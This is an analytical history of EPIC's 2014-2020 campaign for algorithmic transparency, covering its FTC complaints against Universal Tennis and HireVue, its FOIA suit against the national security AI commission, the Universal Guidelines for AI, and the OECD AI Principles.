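# Marc Rotenberg's campaign for algorithmic transparency at EPIC, 2014 to 2020

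## The demand for algorithmic transparency

Algorithmic transparency is the idea that people should be able to learn the factors, logic and data behind an automated decision about them, so that they can contest it. The decision might be a credit score, a place on a no-fly list or a rejected job application. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research center founded in Washington in 1994, ran one of the early organized campaigns for it in the United States. Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer and EPIC's president, led the campaign from its start in 2014 through the rest of the decade.

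EPIC had long objected to government programs that profile travelers by risk. In 2003 Rotenberg told the 9/11 Commission that profiling techniques "are imprecise, they are subject to abuse," and end up serving purposes nobody originally intended. EPIC quoted this warning in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2014), a submission to the White House. The group had also filed complaints with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, about companies including the advertising firm DoubleClick, Microsoft and the data broker ChoicePoint.

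### How a complaint to the FTC works

The FTC's broadest power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC can enforce it in court with its own attorneys.

A practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something material, meaning something that would probably affect consumers' choices, in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers. EPIC's filings relied particularly on one version of this test, which covers claims a company makes to consumers without a reasonable basis. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness requires no false statement, which matters because a company that keeps its scoring formula secret may never have said anything untrue.

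Anyone can file a complaint asking the FTC to investigate, but the agency can't be forced to act on it. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed EPIC's suit to make the FTC enforce an order against Google, ruling that enforcement was the agency's own decision. A complaint is therefore closer to a public argument than to a lawsuit, and the FTC may never answer it.

### The campaign from 2014 to 2019

In January 2014 President Obama announced a review of "big data," the collection and analysis of very large stores of information, and what it meant for privacy. EPIC (2014) and 24 other organizations petitioned the White House science office the next month to let the public comment. They also proposed questions for the review, including how companies and agencies could be more transparent, "for example, by publishing algorithms." The White House opened a comment period less than a month later.

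In its own comments that April, EPIC called for an end to "opaque algorithmic profiling." Its main worry was what the legal scholars Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle had called preemptive predictions. These are judgments about what a person is likely to do, which an institution uses to close off that person's options in advance, as with a no-fly list or a finding that someone is a bad credit risk. EPIC cited a digital lender that scored applicants in seconds, partly from social network data. It objected that such decisions are often made in secret, without human involvement and with no clear recourse for people who think them wrong.

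Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy organization, published six requirements that a coalition of 22 groups wanted in the White House's final report. One was that the algorithms used in big data "be made available to the public," and another was independent oversight of the data and the algorithms. Then, in October 2014, Rotenberg spoke at a forum in Tokyo held by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to EPIC (2014), he urged the member countries to endorse "algorithmic transparency," the principle that data processes affecting individuals should be public.

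Sources disagree about whether the campaign started in 2014 or 2015. The petition, the coalition's demand and the Tokyo speech all date from 2014, and in February 2015, EPIC's *White House Report on "Big Data" Explores Price Discrimination, Opaque Decisionmaking* (2015) described "algorithmic transparency" as something EPIC had urged the year before. But in later statements to Congress, EPIC said it had launched an international campaign in 2015. That year it set up an algorithmic transparency program, and Rotenberg spoke at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency.

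At UNESCO, Rotenberg said that "knowledge of the algorithm is a fundamental right, a human right." According to EPIC's account of the speech, he tied the claim to decisions about jobs, schooling, housing and commerce, and warned that these would become harder to examine as more of them were automated. Section 5 could not support nearly so broad a claim. A person with a human right to an explanation does not have to prove substantial injury or show that a company misled anyone, and can assert the right against a government as well as a business. The closest legal basis was in Europe, where a 1995 directive already gave people a right to know the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them, a right with no general equivalent in American law.

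Rotenberg brought the subject to a wider readership in 2016 with "Bias by Computer," a letter to the *New York Times*. Before a November 2017 hearing on companies' use of algorithms, EPIC (2017) warned a congressional committee that many organizations were making decisions with opaque techniques they did not understand. It sent a similar warning to a Senate committee in December. By March 2019, discrimination had become central to EPIC's argument. EPIC (2019) told a House committee that transparency could reduce bias and proposed basing a federal law on the Universal Guidelines for AI, a set of rights and duties that a coalition had issued in October 2018.

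In August 2018 EPIC advised the FTC to seek legislative authority for algorithmic transparency and asked it to prohibit unfair and deceptive algorithms under existing law. EPIC evidently thought that Section 5 could already be used against some secret algorithms. But it would hardly have advised the FTC to seek new authority if it thought that Section 5 already gave people a general right to inspect them.

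### What EPIC wanted disclosed, and to whom

EPIC's wording changed over these years, and much of the later argument depends on those changes. The 2014 coalition wanted the algorithms themselves. In Tokyo Rotenberg spoke of data processes. EPIC (2018) told the UK privacy commissioner that organizations assessing the risks of their data use should have to disclose "the technique for decision making." Elsewhere EPIC asked for "the factors that provide the basis for decisions." New and Castro (2018) quote that passage to dispute it in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*.

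Disclosing source code means handing over the complete set of instructions that a computer runs. A technique can be described in a paragraph. A factor is an input that affected the result, such as two missed payments, and a person can understand it without knowing how to program.

The intended audience for disclosure also varied. Disclosure to everyone helps journalists, researchers and regulators look for patterns of discrimination across thousands of cases, while disclosure to the person affected helps someone who suspects a mistake in a single case. EPIC wanted both, and was more consistent about why it wanted disclosure than about what should be disclosed. Its web page *Big Data and the Future of Privacy* described algorithmic transparency as the public's right to know the data processes that affect their lives "so they can contest decisions made by algorithms." This is probably EPIC's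 most useful definition, because it allows a disclosure to be judged by whether it leaves people better able to contest a decision.

The emphasis on contesting a decision owes much to "The Scored Society," a 2014 law review article by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale. EPIC said its transparency program built on the work of several members of its Advisory Board, and both professors advised EPIC. They wrote about the growing use of scores to rank people as borrowers, workers and tenants, with credit scores as their main example. They argued that safeguards for scoring should draw on the American tradition of due process, which gives a person facing a serious official decision notice and a hearing. They wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness, and individuals to have a real chance to challenge a score that puts them in the wrong category. Neither safeguard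 requires a company to publish its code.

### The Universal Tennis complaint

EPIC's first big test of these ideas at the FTC was a complaint it filed in May 2017 about the Universal Tennis Rating, a number that a proprietary algorithm assigns to each player. Many of the players were under 13. According to EPIC, the score "defines the status of young athletes in all tennis-related activity" and affects their chances of scholarships, education and employment. EPIC also speculated that the score might one day provide a basis for governments to rate citizens. The claim about scholarships is more plausible, since a coach who recruits by rating may never watch a player whose rating is too low.

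Because of the players' ages, EPIC argued that the secret algorithm put children's privacy at risk. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which the FTC enforces, generally requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13.

EPIC's broader Section 5 claim was that "secret algorithms are unfair and deceptive," that they conceal bias and that they deprive consumers of opportunities. The unfairness claim fits the legal test fairly well, because losing a scholarship is a substantial injury and a junior player can hardly avoid a rating that coaches and tournaments rely on. The company could answer that ratings produce closer matches and that secrecy protects its investment, so the outcome would depend on whether those benefits outweigh the injury. Deception is harder to establish. Withholding the formula misleads families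 only if knowing how the company calculated the rating would change how they treat it, which is possible but would need evidence.

In May 2018, EPIC again asked the FTC to act. That August, it asked the agency to make the algorithm public and was still calling for action on its "repeated complaints." The FTC took no public enforcement action. EPIC filed a complaint about the hiring firm HireVue in 2019. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reported that this complaint and the earlier one led to EPIC's February 2020 petition for FTC rules on AI.

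As a better model EPIC pointed to Elo, the rating system best known from chess, which it called objective, provable and transparent. The whole method fits in two lines. The first gives the score that player A should expect against player B, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The second updates A's rating after the match:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

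K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose A has a rating of 1600 and B has 1400. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.7597, the same figure a University at Buffalo computer science page gives for a 200-point gap. With K = 32, a win adds 32 × (1 − 0.7597), or about 7.7 points, raising A's rating to 1607.7. A loss lowers it by about 24.3 points, to 1575.7.

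A parent with a calculator can check this. If the published rating after the win were 1603, the parent could show that it was wrong and ask for a correction. EPIC complained that nobody could do the same with the Universal Tennis Rating. Elo is also used in tennis. Tennis Abstract's *An Introduction to Tennis Elo* applies the formula to Rafael Nadal, rated 2203, and Denis Shapovalov, rated 1947, and gives Nadal an 81.4% chance of winning a rematch.

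Outsiders can still check some aspects of a secret algorithm, though. *An updated assessment of the predictive accuracy of World Tennis Number* (Kiely, Mayew and Mayew, 2025) used 4,174 matches between junior and college players to compare the predictive accuracy of the Universal Tennis Rating with that of a rival system. The comparison required ratings and results, but not the formula. This kind of study can show whether a rating works well on average, but not whether a particular 12-year-old's rating is based on a match somebody entered incorrectly. EPIC wanted people to be able to ask that kind of question.

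### The same demand made of government

EPIC had stronger tools against the government. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) allows anyone to request records from a federal agency and to sue if the agency refuses. In 2014, EPIC used it to seek documents about the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, a system at US Customs and Border Protection. EPIC (2015) said the agency combined government, commercial and internet data and then used secret tools to assign "risk assessments" to travelers, including citizens on domestic flights. EPIC sued when the agency withheld information.

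EPIC's best-known case of this kind concerned the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body of 15 members that Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national defense. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired it. Levine (2020) reports in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that EPIC counted more than a dozen meetings and over 100 briefings in six months, with none of the meetings open to the public. In September 2019 EPIC asked for the commission's records and for access to its future meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued two weeks later.

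Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC an emergency order for the records because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm. But in December 2019 he rejected the government's main defense, that the commission was not an "agency" under FOIA, because the law covers any establishment in the executive branch and Congress had placed the commission there. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes him comparing the government, which had invited him not to read the statute literally, to "a stranger offering candy to a child." The commission began releasing past records the following January.

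The commission's meetings remained in dispute. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. The government now argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be an advisory committee. On June 1, 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that it could be both. McFadden compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it had to look back to existing documents under FOIA and forward to future meetings under the committee law. He dismissed EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act because that law defines an agency more narrowly than FOIA does, and the commission lacked the independent authority that the definition requires. EPIC (2020)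 reported that the commission then announced its first public plenary meeting for July 20.

EPIC won access to the commission's papers and meetings, though the case did not concern an algorithm. EPIC could get a ruling within months because Congress had already required federal bodies to be open and let outsiders enforce that requirement in court. No comparable law covered a private company's rating formula, such as the one in the tennis complaint.

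### Would disclosure explain anything?

Elo is an easy case for transparency because a person wrote the rule, and it needs only two ratings, a result and a constant. In machine learning, developers fit a system to examples, and what the system learns is spread across a great many numerical weights that mean nothing to a reader. New and Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, make this a central objection to EPIC. They cite Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted disease better than other methods, but its developers could not explain how.

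Their other example may be more damaging, because it involves more ordinary software. When Reddit released part of the algorithm that ranks its posts, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what that part did. If experts cannot agree about published code, an ordinary person who is refused a loan gains little from receiving the code behind the decision.

The objection applies directly to the 2014 demand for published algorithms. The law review article *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* distinguishes three obstacles for outsiders: the systems are technically complex, companies claim them as trade secrets, and their management is out of view. Publishing code addresses the secrecy but not the complexity. *Algorithmic transparency* (2016), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that FTC Commissioner Julie Brill acknowledged this problem in December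 2015, the same month as Rotenberg's UNESCO speech. Brill suggested that companies examine their own data use for unfair or discriminatory effects, which is much less than EPIC was asking for.

New and Castro also warn about gaming. Once website owners knew what raised a page in Google's rankings, they stuffed their pages with hidden text. New and Castro blame PageRank, which scores pages by the links between them, not their text, but people manipulated links too. The seriousness of the problem depends on what the formula measures. Keywords are a stand-in for relevance that anybody can fake, while tennis results are harder to fake. Players also have little reason to choose opponents tactically under Elo. In the example above, the stronger player has a 76% chance of gaining 7.7 points and a 24% chance of losing 24.3, which averages out to zero as long as both ratings are accurate.

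The trade secret objection is strongest against the tennis request, because the algorithm EPIC wanted published was the core of the company's product and a competitor could have copied it. It is weaker against Citron and Pasquale's proposal that regulators test scoring systems, because an agency could run the tests in confidence. It has little force against telling a player which matches went into her rating and how much each one counted.

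EPIC's critics also see a double standard. New and Castro observe that employers do not publish their notes on every résumé, and they ask why an algorithm's decisions should have to be explained when a biased manager's do not. They add that the law already requires reasons for some important decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, whether or not a computer made them, and conclude that new duties aimed at algorithms would be redundant. But the lending example supports EPIC's case at least as much, because it shows that an institution can give reasons without disclosing its software. The redundancy argument also fails wherever no such law exists. New and Castro concede that a bank has an incentive to fix its model because bad lending decisions lose it money, but that this incentive may be missing where errors mostly harm the person judged, as with parole. Wrong ratings of young athletes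 seem closer to the parole case than to the lending one.

The better version of the demand is for the factors and reasons behind a decision and a means of challenging it, with source code secondary. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Algorithmic Transparency*, Rotenberg (2022) defines the goal as accurate and fair decisions about individuals. He grants that bias gets harder to detect as AI techniques become more complex, and that the organizations using them often do not fully understand them, but he sees this as a reason to insist on transparency. European law was moving in a similar direction. In May 2018 EPIC welcomed a revised Council of Europe privacy convention that gives people a right to "knowledge of the reasoning" behind the processing of their data, with no mention of code.

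New and Castro argue that the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain, so a strict duty to explain could push companies toward less accurate ones. They think this would be a bad trade-off in a self-driving car. It looks more acceptable in hiring or lending, where a small loss of accuracy would not kill anyone and a person may have to live with the result for years. A company might also give a plausible reason for a decision that its system reached some other way, and the person receiving it could not tell. Somebody has to be able to test the explanation against the system itself, and somebody needs the power to reverse the decision. A rejected applicant could not secure either through a complaint under Section 5.

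## The Universal Guidelines, the OECD AI Principles and the AI Policy Sourcebook

For four years EPIC had made its demand in letters, speeches and complaints, and the wording varied. A regulator could more easily apply a fixed text, particularly one that others had signed. By mid-2019 EPIC had two such texts. The first came from the Public Voice, a coalition that EPIC set up in the 1990s to bring civil society into decisions about the internet, and the second came from the OECD.

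### The twelve Universal Guidelines

The Public Voice coalition issued the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* on October 23, 2018 in Brussels, where the world's data protection commissioners were holding their annual conference. In about a page, the guidelines set out two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. They put the main responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI systems.

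The right to transparency entitles people to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome." The list does not include source code. In an explanatory memorandum, the Public Voice said that its main concern was the person facing an adverse decision. It accepted that this person might not be able to interpret the basis for it, but insisted that an explanation must still be possible. This rule is so demanding that Deep Patient, a hospital system whose developers could not say how it predicted disease, would probably fail it however accurate its predictions were.

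The right to human determination is a right to "a final determination made by a person." Read literally, it would require someone to approve every automated decision, including a self-driving car's decision to brake. The memorandum acknowledges that this is often impractical and calls instead for a human assessment of the outcome when a system fails. That works for a car crash but is less clear for a loan, where the applicant may think the system failed and the bank may think it worked. The text also doesn't require the human reviewer to have enough information or authority to reach a different result, so a clerk who simply approved the system's output might satisfy it.

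Seven of the obligations concern how an institution builds and runs a system. The institution must identify itself to the public, prevent unfair bias, and evaluate the system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it. It must also ensure that decisions are accurate, know where the data came from, control physical dangers and guard against cyberattack. The memorandum makes the duty to evaluate stricter by saying that a project with substantial risks should not go ahead. Fairness would be the hardest of the seven for a regulator to apply because, according to the memorandum, all automated systems reflect bias and there is "no simple answer" to which bias is unfair.

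The eighth obligation is to terminate a system if human control of it "is no longer possible." A draft that the Public Voice circulated two weeks before the launch would have applied earlier, when an institution "will lose control." The final wording is easier to apply because nobody has to predict a loss of control. But the obligation may take effect too late, since an institution that can't control a system may not be able to switch it off either.

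The first prohibition bars any institution from maintaining "a secret profiling system," but doesn't define what has to be secret. It seems to cover US border officials' use of undisclosed tools to make risk assessments of travelers. The Universal Tennis Rating is a harder case, because players know that the rating exists and who produces it, but not how the company calculates it. The memorandum suggests a narrow reading by deriving the ban from the duty to identify the operator, but it also says that the ban should make independent accountability possible, which points to a broader one.

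The second prohibition, on unitary scoring, bars national governments from giving their citizens or residents a "general-purpose score." The draft had banned any score, which would have included a tax office's estimate of who is likely to cheat. The coalition was worried about a single number that determines in advance how a person will fare in many parts of life. The ban leaves out companies because, according to the memorandum, competition and regulation might restrain a private score, whereas nothing could counterbalance a government's. EPIC's own tennis complaint weakens that argument, since it described a private rating that players could not opt out of. The ban also does not cover a city or province that scores its residents.

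### Who wrote and endorsed the Guidelines

According to the OECD's profile page *Marc Rotenberg*, he "helped draft" the Guidelines. This is a biographical note, not a record of the drafting, but it fits the other evidence. The draft was open for comment, and the coalition changed it before the launch. It added a duty to evaluate a system before deploying it and dropped a requirement that decisions be replicable. It also dropped a rule against institutions using data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, which is a surprising omission in a text from a privacy group.

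EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 organizations had endorsed the guidelines at launch. By March 2019, EPIC (2019) put the total at more than 250 experts and 60 organizations in over 40 countries. They included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European Consumer Organization and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Union's data protection supervisor, also endorsed the guidelines. This support is broad, but the count includes no governments.

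EPIC tried to get official bodies to take up the Guidelines. Three days after the launch, EPIC (2018) submitted them to the National Science Foundation for the US government's strategic plan on AI. The following April, it recommended that the border agency adopt them.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD was a more promising route to government support. EPIC belonged to CSISAC, the council that serves as the OECD's official channel for civil society. In *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), CSISAC announced a plan to propose the Guidelines as a reference for OECD policy. In November 2018 Rotenberg went to Paris and urged the member countries to endorse them. In his prepared remarks (Rotenberg, 2018, *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*), he called the ban on unitary scoring "perhaps the most important principle" and cited reports of social credit scoring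 in China. He warned that such systems would be too easy to adopt and harder to control once in use.

The OECD wrote its own text instead. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted on May 22 of that year, sets out five principles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. Human-centred values and fairness
3. Transparency and explainability
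4. Robustness, security and safety
5. Accountability

The OECD AI Principles contain no prohibitions. The OECD's 36 member countries and six others signed up to them at once. EPIC later told the FTC that these 42 countries included "the G20 nations," but China and India were not among them. That June, the G20's leaders welcomed a separate set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

Rotenberg's role is easier to establish here because the OECD published a list of its expert group's members. He was one of two members from CSISAC in a group of more than 50, which also included government officials and staff from IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee then drew on its work to draft the Recommendation.

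EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) credited civil society and the Public Voice with "a key role." The United States Council for International Business, a business group, also said that its members "contributed directly" to the principles, and stressed that these "are not prescriptive" (USCIB, 2019). Both claims could be true, since more than 50 people took part.

The wording offers some further evidence. Both texts refer to the "factors" and "logic" behind a decision, but European data protection law had referred to the logic of automated decisions since 1995, so it may have been the source for both. The OECD text also gives a "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. "Human determination" is a less common phrase, and it may well have come from the Guidelines, which had used it seven months earlier.

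### A rejected loan applicant under each text

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. Its scoring system, bought from another company, counted a payment missed by someone else with the same name.

Under the Guidelines, she may learn that the missed payment was a factor, how the system weighed it and what technique produced the score. A person must make the final decision, and the bank must ensure the quality of its data. These duties apply to every public or private institution that develops or deploys such a system, including the company that built this one. The Guidelines do not mention a right to challenge the decision, so she would have to use the right to human determination to get her challenge heard.

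Under the OECD's principle on transparency and explainability, as adopted in 2019, "AI actors" should provide meaningful information to help people understand AI in general, tell them when they are dealing with it, let those affected by an outcome understand it, and let those harmed by an outcome challenge it. For a challenge, the information must be "plain and easy-to-understand" and cover the factors and logic behind the outcome, but it need not cover the techniques. AI actors are those who play an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including anyone who deploys or operates it, so the bank and its supplier both qualify.

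The OECD text serves her better in some ways, because it explicitly mentions challenging a decision and calls for an explanation she can follow. But the text says only that the bank "should" provide one, in a form "appropriate to the context," and it doesn't require anyone in particular to hear her objection. Human review is only an example of a safeguard the bank might adopt.

An applicant refused a loan could not sue under either the Universal Guidelines or the OECD AI Principles. The OECD describes its Recommendations as "not legally binding," though it expects adhering governments to do their best to carry them out. In the United States, the existing law that makes lenders give reasons for a refusal would help the applicant more.

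### The AI Policy Sourcebook

In September 2019 EPIC published the two texts, along with other policy documents, in a 216-page paperback, *The AI Policy Sourcebook 2019* (Rotenberg, 2019). EPIC's list of the contents included the European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, a White House executive order on American leadership in AI, and a joint statement by Canada and France. It also included recommendations from two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for computer scientists and the IEEE for electrical engineers. The oldest document listed was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, which require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority.

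Rotenberg's introduction describes two possible futures. In one, AI helps people to work and offers solutions that they can accept or reject using their own judgment. In the other, it displaces workers, entrenches existing social problems and hides its results in "layers of complexity and opacity that humans simply come to accept." The two futures differ largely in whether people can still question a result, which had been EPIC's concern since 2014.

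According to EPIC, the 2020 edition added the Beijing AI Principles, principles from the Defense Innovation Board (which advises the Pentagon), policy surveys and national AI strategies.

EPIC (2019) announced the Sourcebook as the "first reference book on AI policy." CSISAC (2019) and *AI Frameworks*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), repeated the claim. Neither is independent confirmation, because Rotenberg sat on CSISAC's steering committee and later founded CAIDP. The claim is plausible, since nearly all the main documents listed for the first edition dated from 2018 or 2019.

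EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, filed with the FTC in February 2020, cites pages 111–21 of the new edition of the Sourcebook for the OECD text, 170–75 for the Universal Guidelines, and 144–46 and 157–68 for the ACM and IEEE statements. Each citation follows one to the original document, so the Sourcebook made the texts easier for an FTC lawyer to find but added no authority. The petition was right to call these texts "widely adopted," but it also called them "legal standards," and they were not law.

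### Voluntary standards, partly EPIC's own

Paul Nemitz, an adviser on justice policy at the European Commission, wrote that the first edition contained "a lot of interesting prose" but "no binding law," in a post that EPIC reprinted as praise. He added that the more valuable a corporation was, the less its statements on AI ethics meant. He was right about the lack of binding law in the texts that mattered most to EPIC. The executive order instructed federal agencies but gave consumers no rights.

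The voluntary status of the Universal Guidelines and the OECD AI Principles was less damaging at the FTC than it would have been in court. EPIC cited both texts in its 2019 complaint against HireVue, but it was asking the agency to enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, not the texts themselves. The FTC may treat established public policy as one piece of evidence that a practice is unfair, and a voluntary standard can be evidence of such a policy if enough governments have endorsed it.

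A more awkward objection is that EPIC was citing standards it had helped to write. This is a serious problem for the Universal Guidelines, because EPIC's own coalition issued them, its president helped draft them, and the endorsers already agreed with them. The objection is much weaker for the OECD text. Rotenberg was one of more than 50 participants, business groups also took part, and 42 governments, including the United States, accepted the result. EPIC could fairly tell an American agency that its own government had endorsed the idea of explaining decisions to the people they harm. But the government had endorsed only a qualified and voluntary version, without any of the Universal Guidelines' bans.

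Rotenberg wanted more than that even before the OECD finished its principles. In April 2019 the *New York Times* printed his letter "The Battle Over Artificial Intelligence," which credited the White House with backing the OECD's work. In the letter, as excerpted in CAIDP's *Commentaries*, he called on the United States to join other democratic countries in setting "red lines for certain A.I. applications." He had told the OECD that a red line should hold whatever benefits a system promised. He argued in the letter that countries wanting to preserve fundamental rights "must act before it is too late." An agreement among democracies might have kept scoring systems like China's, which worried him most, from spreading, though it would not have helped people in China.

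### Later revisions and binding law

The OECD has revised its text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to cover systems that generate content. The May 2024 changes matter more to the loan applicant. AI actors should now give plain information about data, factors, processes or logic only "where feasible and useful." They should still provide information that lets her challenge the result, but the text no longer specifies that this information must be plain or cover the factors and logic. The revision also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight." The OECD moved closer to the Guidelines' termination obligation by asking for ways to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm, though its provision would apply well before anyone had lost control of the system.

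Binding law now covers part of the Guidelines. *The AI Policy Sourcebook* (Rotenberg and Kyriakides, 2025), a 566-page successor published by CAIDP, includes the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and a section of national laws, so Nemitz's remark would no longer be true of the book. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) points out that the AI Act forbids social scoring, while the treaty only urges countries to consider bans or moratoriums.

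The Act's ban has applied since February 2025. It is broader than the Guidelines' ban on unitary scoring because it covers companies as well as governments, but narrower because it applies to a score only if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. Randolph and Rotenberg trace today's prohibitions to early frameworks such as the Guidelines, but the resemblance does not show that European lawmakers got the idea there. The Act contains no general ban on secret profiling.

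## The 2019 complaint against HireVue

On November 6, 2019, EPIC asked the FTC to investigate HireVue for unfair and deceptive practices. HireVue, based in Utah, sells software that lets employers interview applicants by recorded video, and its scores could decide who got a job. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) was also an early attempt to use the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines against a particular product.

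### How HireVue scored an applicant

Applicants who took HireVue's AI assessment read questions on a phone or laptop and recorded their answers, with no human interviewer. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, said in a *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Press Herald that a standard assessment took 30 minutes and contained half a dozen questions. Some applicants also played short games, many of them versions of established memory and reasoning tests.

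The software turned her recording into data on her words, her voice and the movements of her face. EPIC's *In re HireVue* quotes the company's figure of "tens of thousands of data points" per interview, while Mondragon put the number as high as 500,000. The exact count probably matters little, since measuring an eyebrow many times a second quickly produces thousands of numbers.

HireVue then compared the applicant with the employer's top performers, using a model built from data on them. She scored well if her interview resembled theirs. EPIC's lawyers quoted a warning to students from a University of Maryland business school guide: "Robots compare you against existing success stories." The employer could use her score to decide whether she advanced, but she never saw it or learned what had raised or lowered it.

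EPIC told the FTC that 700 companies relied on these assessments, but 700 was roughly HireVue's entire customer base, and many customers had people watch the videos. *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (The Washington Post, 2019) reports that more than 100 employers had used the AI assessments on over a million candidates. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) cites chief executive Kevin Parker's estimate that about 20% of customers used automated scoring, which would be about 140 companies. EPIC's figure was therefore several times too high, though the number of applicants assessed was still large.

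### Did HireVue use facial recognition?

HireVue assured applicants that it did not use facial recognition technology or track their features "for identity recognition purposes." EPIC called this deceptive, relying on an FTC definition of facial recognition that includes "technologies that analyze facial geometry to predict demographic characteristics, expression, or emotions." HireVue's software plainly did something of that kind. HireVue used the term more narrowly, for software that identifies people by their faces, which its product was not meant to do.

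The FTC's definition came from a 2012 staff report on best practices, and companies had no legal duty to adopt it. EPIC's case page also ends its quotation of HireVue's denial at "technology," omitting "for identity recognition purposes," though the complaint quotes the whole sentence. The omitted words help HireVue because they suggest that the company was denying only that it identified people, although a hurried applicant might well conclude that the software ignored her face.

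To win, the FTC would have had to show that reasonable applicants were likely to be misled in this way. HireVue could have pointed out that it openly advertised its analysis of facial expressions, as EPIC itself acknowledged. EPIC cited the FTC's 2019 case against Facebook as a precedent, but that case concerned what Facebook had told users about their control over facial data, not the meaning of "facial recognition."

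EPIC probably could have made a better deception claim. HireVue advertised that it could measure "emotional intelligence" and "cognitive ability," and a company needs a reasonable basis for claims like these. EPIC disputed the accuracy of the assessments, but only as part of its unfairness claim.

### Was the scoring unfair?

For the unfairness claim, EPIC had to show a substantial injury that applicants could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

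EPIC alleged two injuries. One was to privacy, because HireVue analyzed people's faces and voices with a secret method they could not meaningfully consent to. The other was financial, because applicants lost work and had to spend money looking for more. EPIC described the lost jobs as lost "opportunities to contract," probably because the FTC Act protects consumers and a job applicant isn't buying anything. Losing a job is certainly a substantial injury, but every method of hiring turns people away, so EPIC also needed evidence that HireVue's scores led employers to reject the wrong applicants.

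EPIC's case was strongest on whether applicants could avoid the harm. An applicant who refused the assessment would often have to give up on the job, and she could not adapt to a scoring method that nobody had explained. Parker later told Wired (*Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, 2021) that some employers let candidates opt out. That would help an applicant only if she had applied to one of those employers and was confident that opting out would not count against her.

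On benefits, EPIC argued that HireVue had not demonstrated a legitimate purpose and that employers had other ways to evaluate applicants. This was the weakest part of the claim. In a contested case, the FTC would carry the burden of proof, and HireVue could point to cheaper, faster hiring in which every applicant answered the same questions. Older methods also have serious faults. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies that found no decline in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. EPIC would have had an easier case against facial analysis alone, because an employer could drop it and keep the standardized interview.

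### The OECD AI Principles as public policy

EPIC also argued that HireVue had violated the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines. It called the OECD Principles "established public policies" under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC Act provision that defines unfairness, but claimed no legal role under the Act for the Universal Guidelines. The distinction was sensible because only the OECD Principles had the backing of governments.

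According to EPIC, the FTC "is expected to consider" established public policies. The statute only permits the agency to consider them as evidence, along with all the other evidence, and they "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. Congress added this limit in 1994, after a period when the FTC used public policy much more freely. FTC (2003) gives the example of a proposed rule that would have confined advertisers of over-the-counter drugs to the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels, with little attention to whether other wording hurt anyone.

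It is also doubtful that the OECD AI Principles counted as "established," since they were less than six months old when EPIC filed. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a policy it relied on heavily should appear in formal sources such as statutes, court decisions or the Constitution. A voluntary international recommendation fits that description poorly. The FTC could still have treated the principles as modest support for the view that people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them, but EPIC would have had to prove the injury separately.

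### The evidence on bias and disability

EPIC had little direct evidence of how HireVue's models treated different groups, partly because of the secrecy it was complaining about. Earlier in 2019, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues had observed in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that little was known about how companies used algorithms in hiring.

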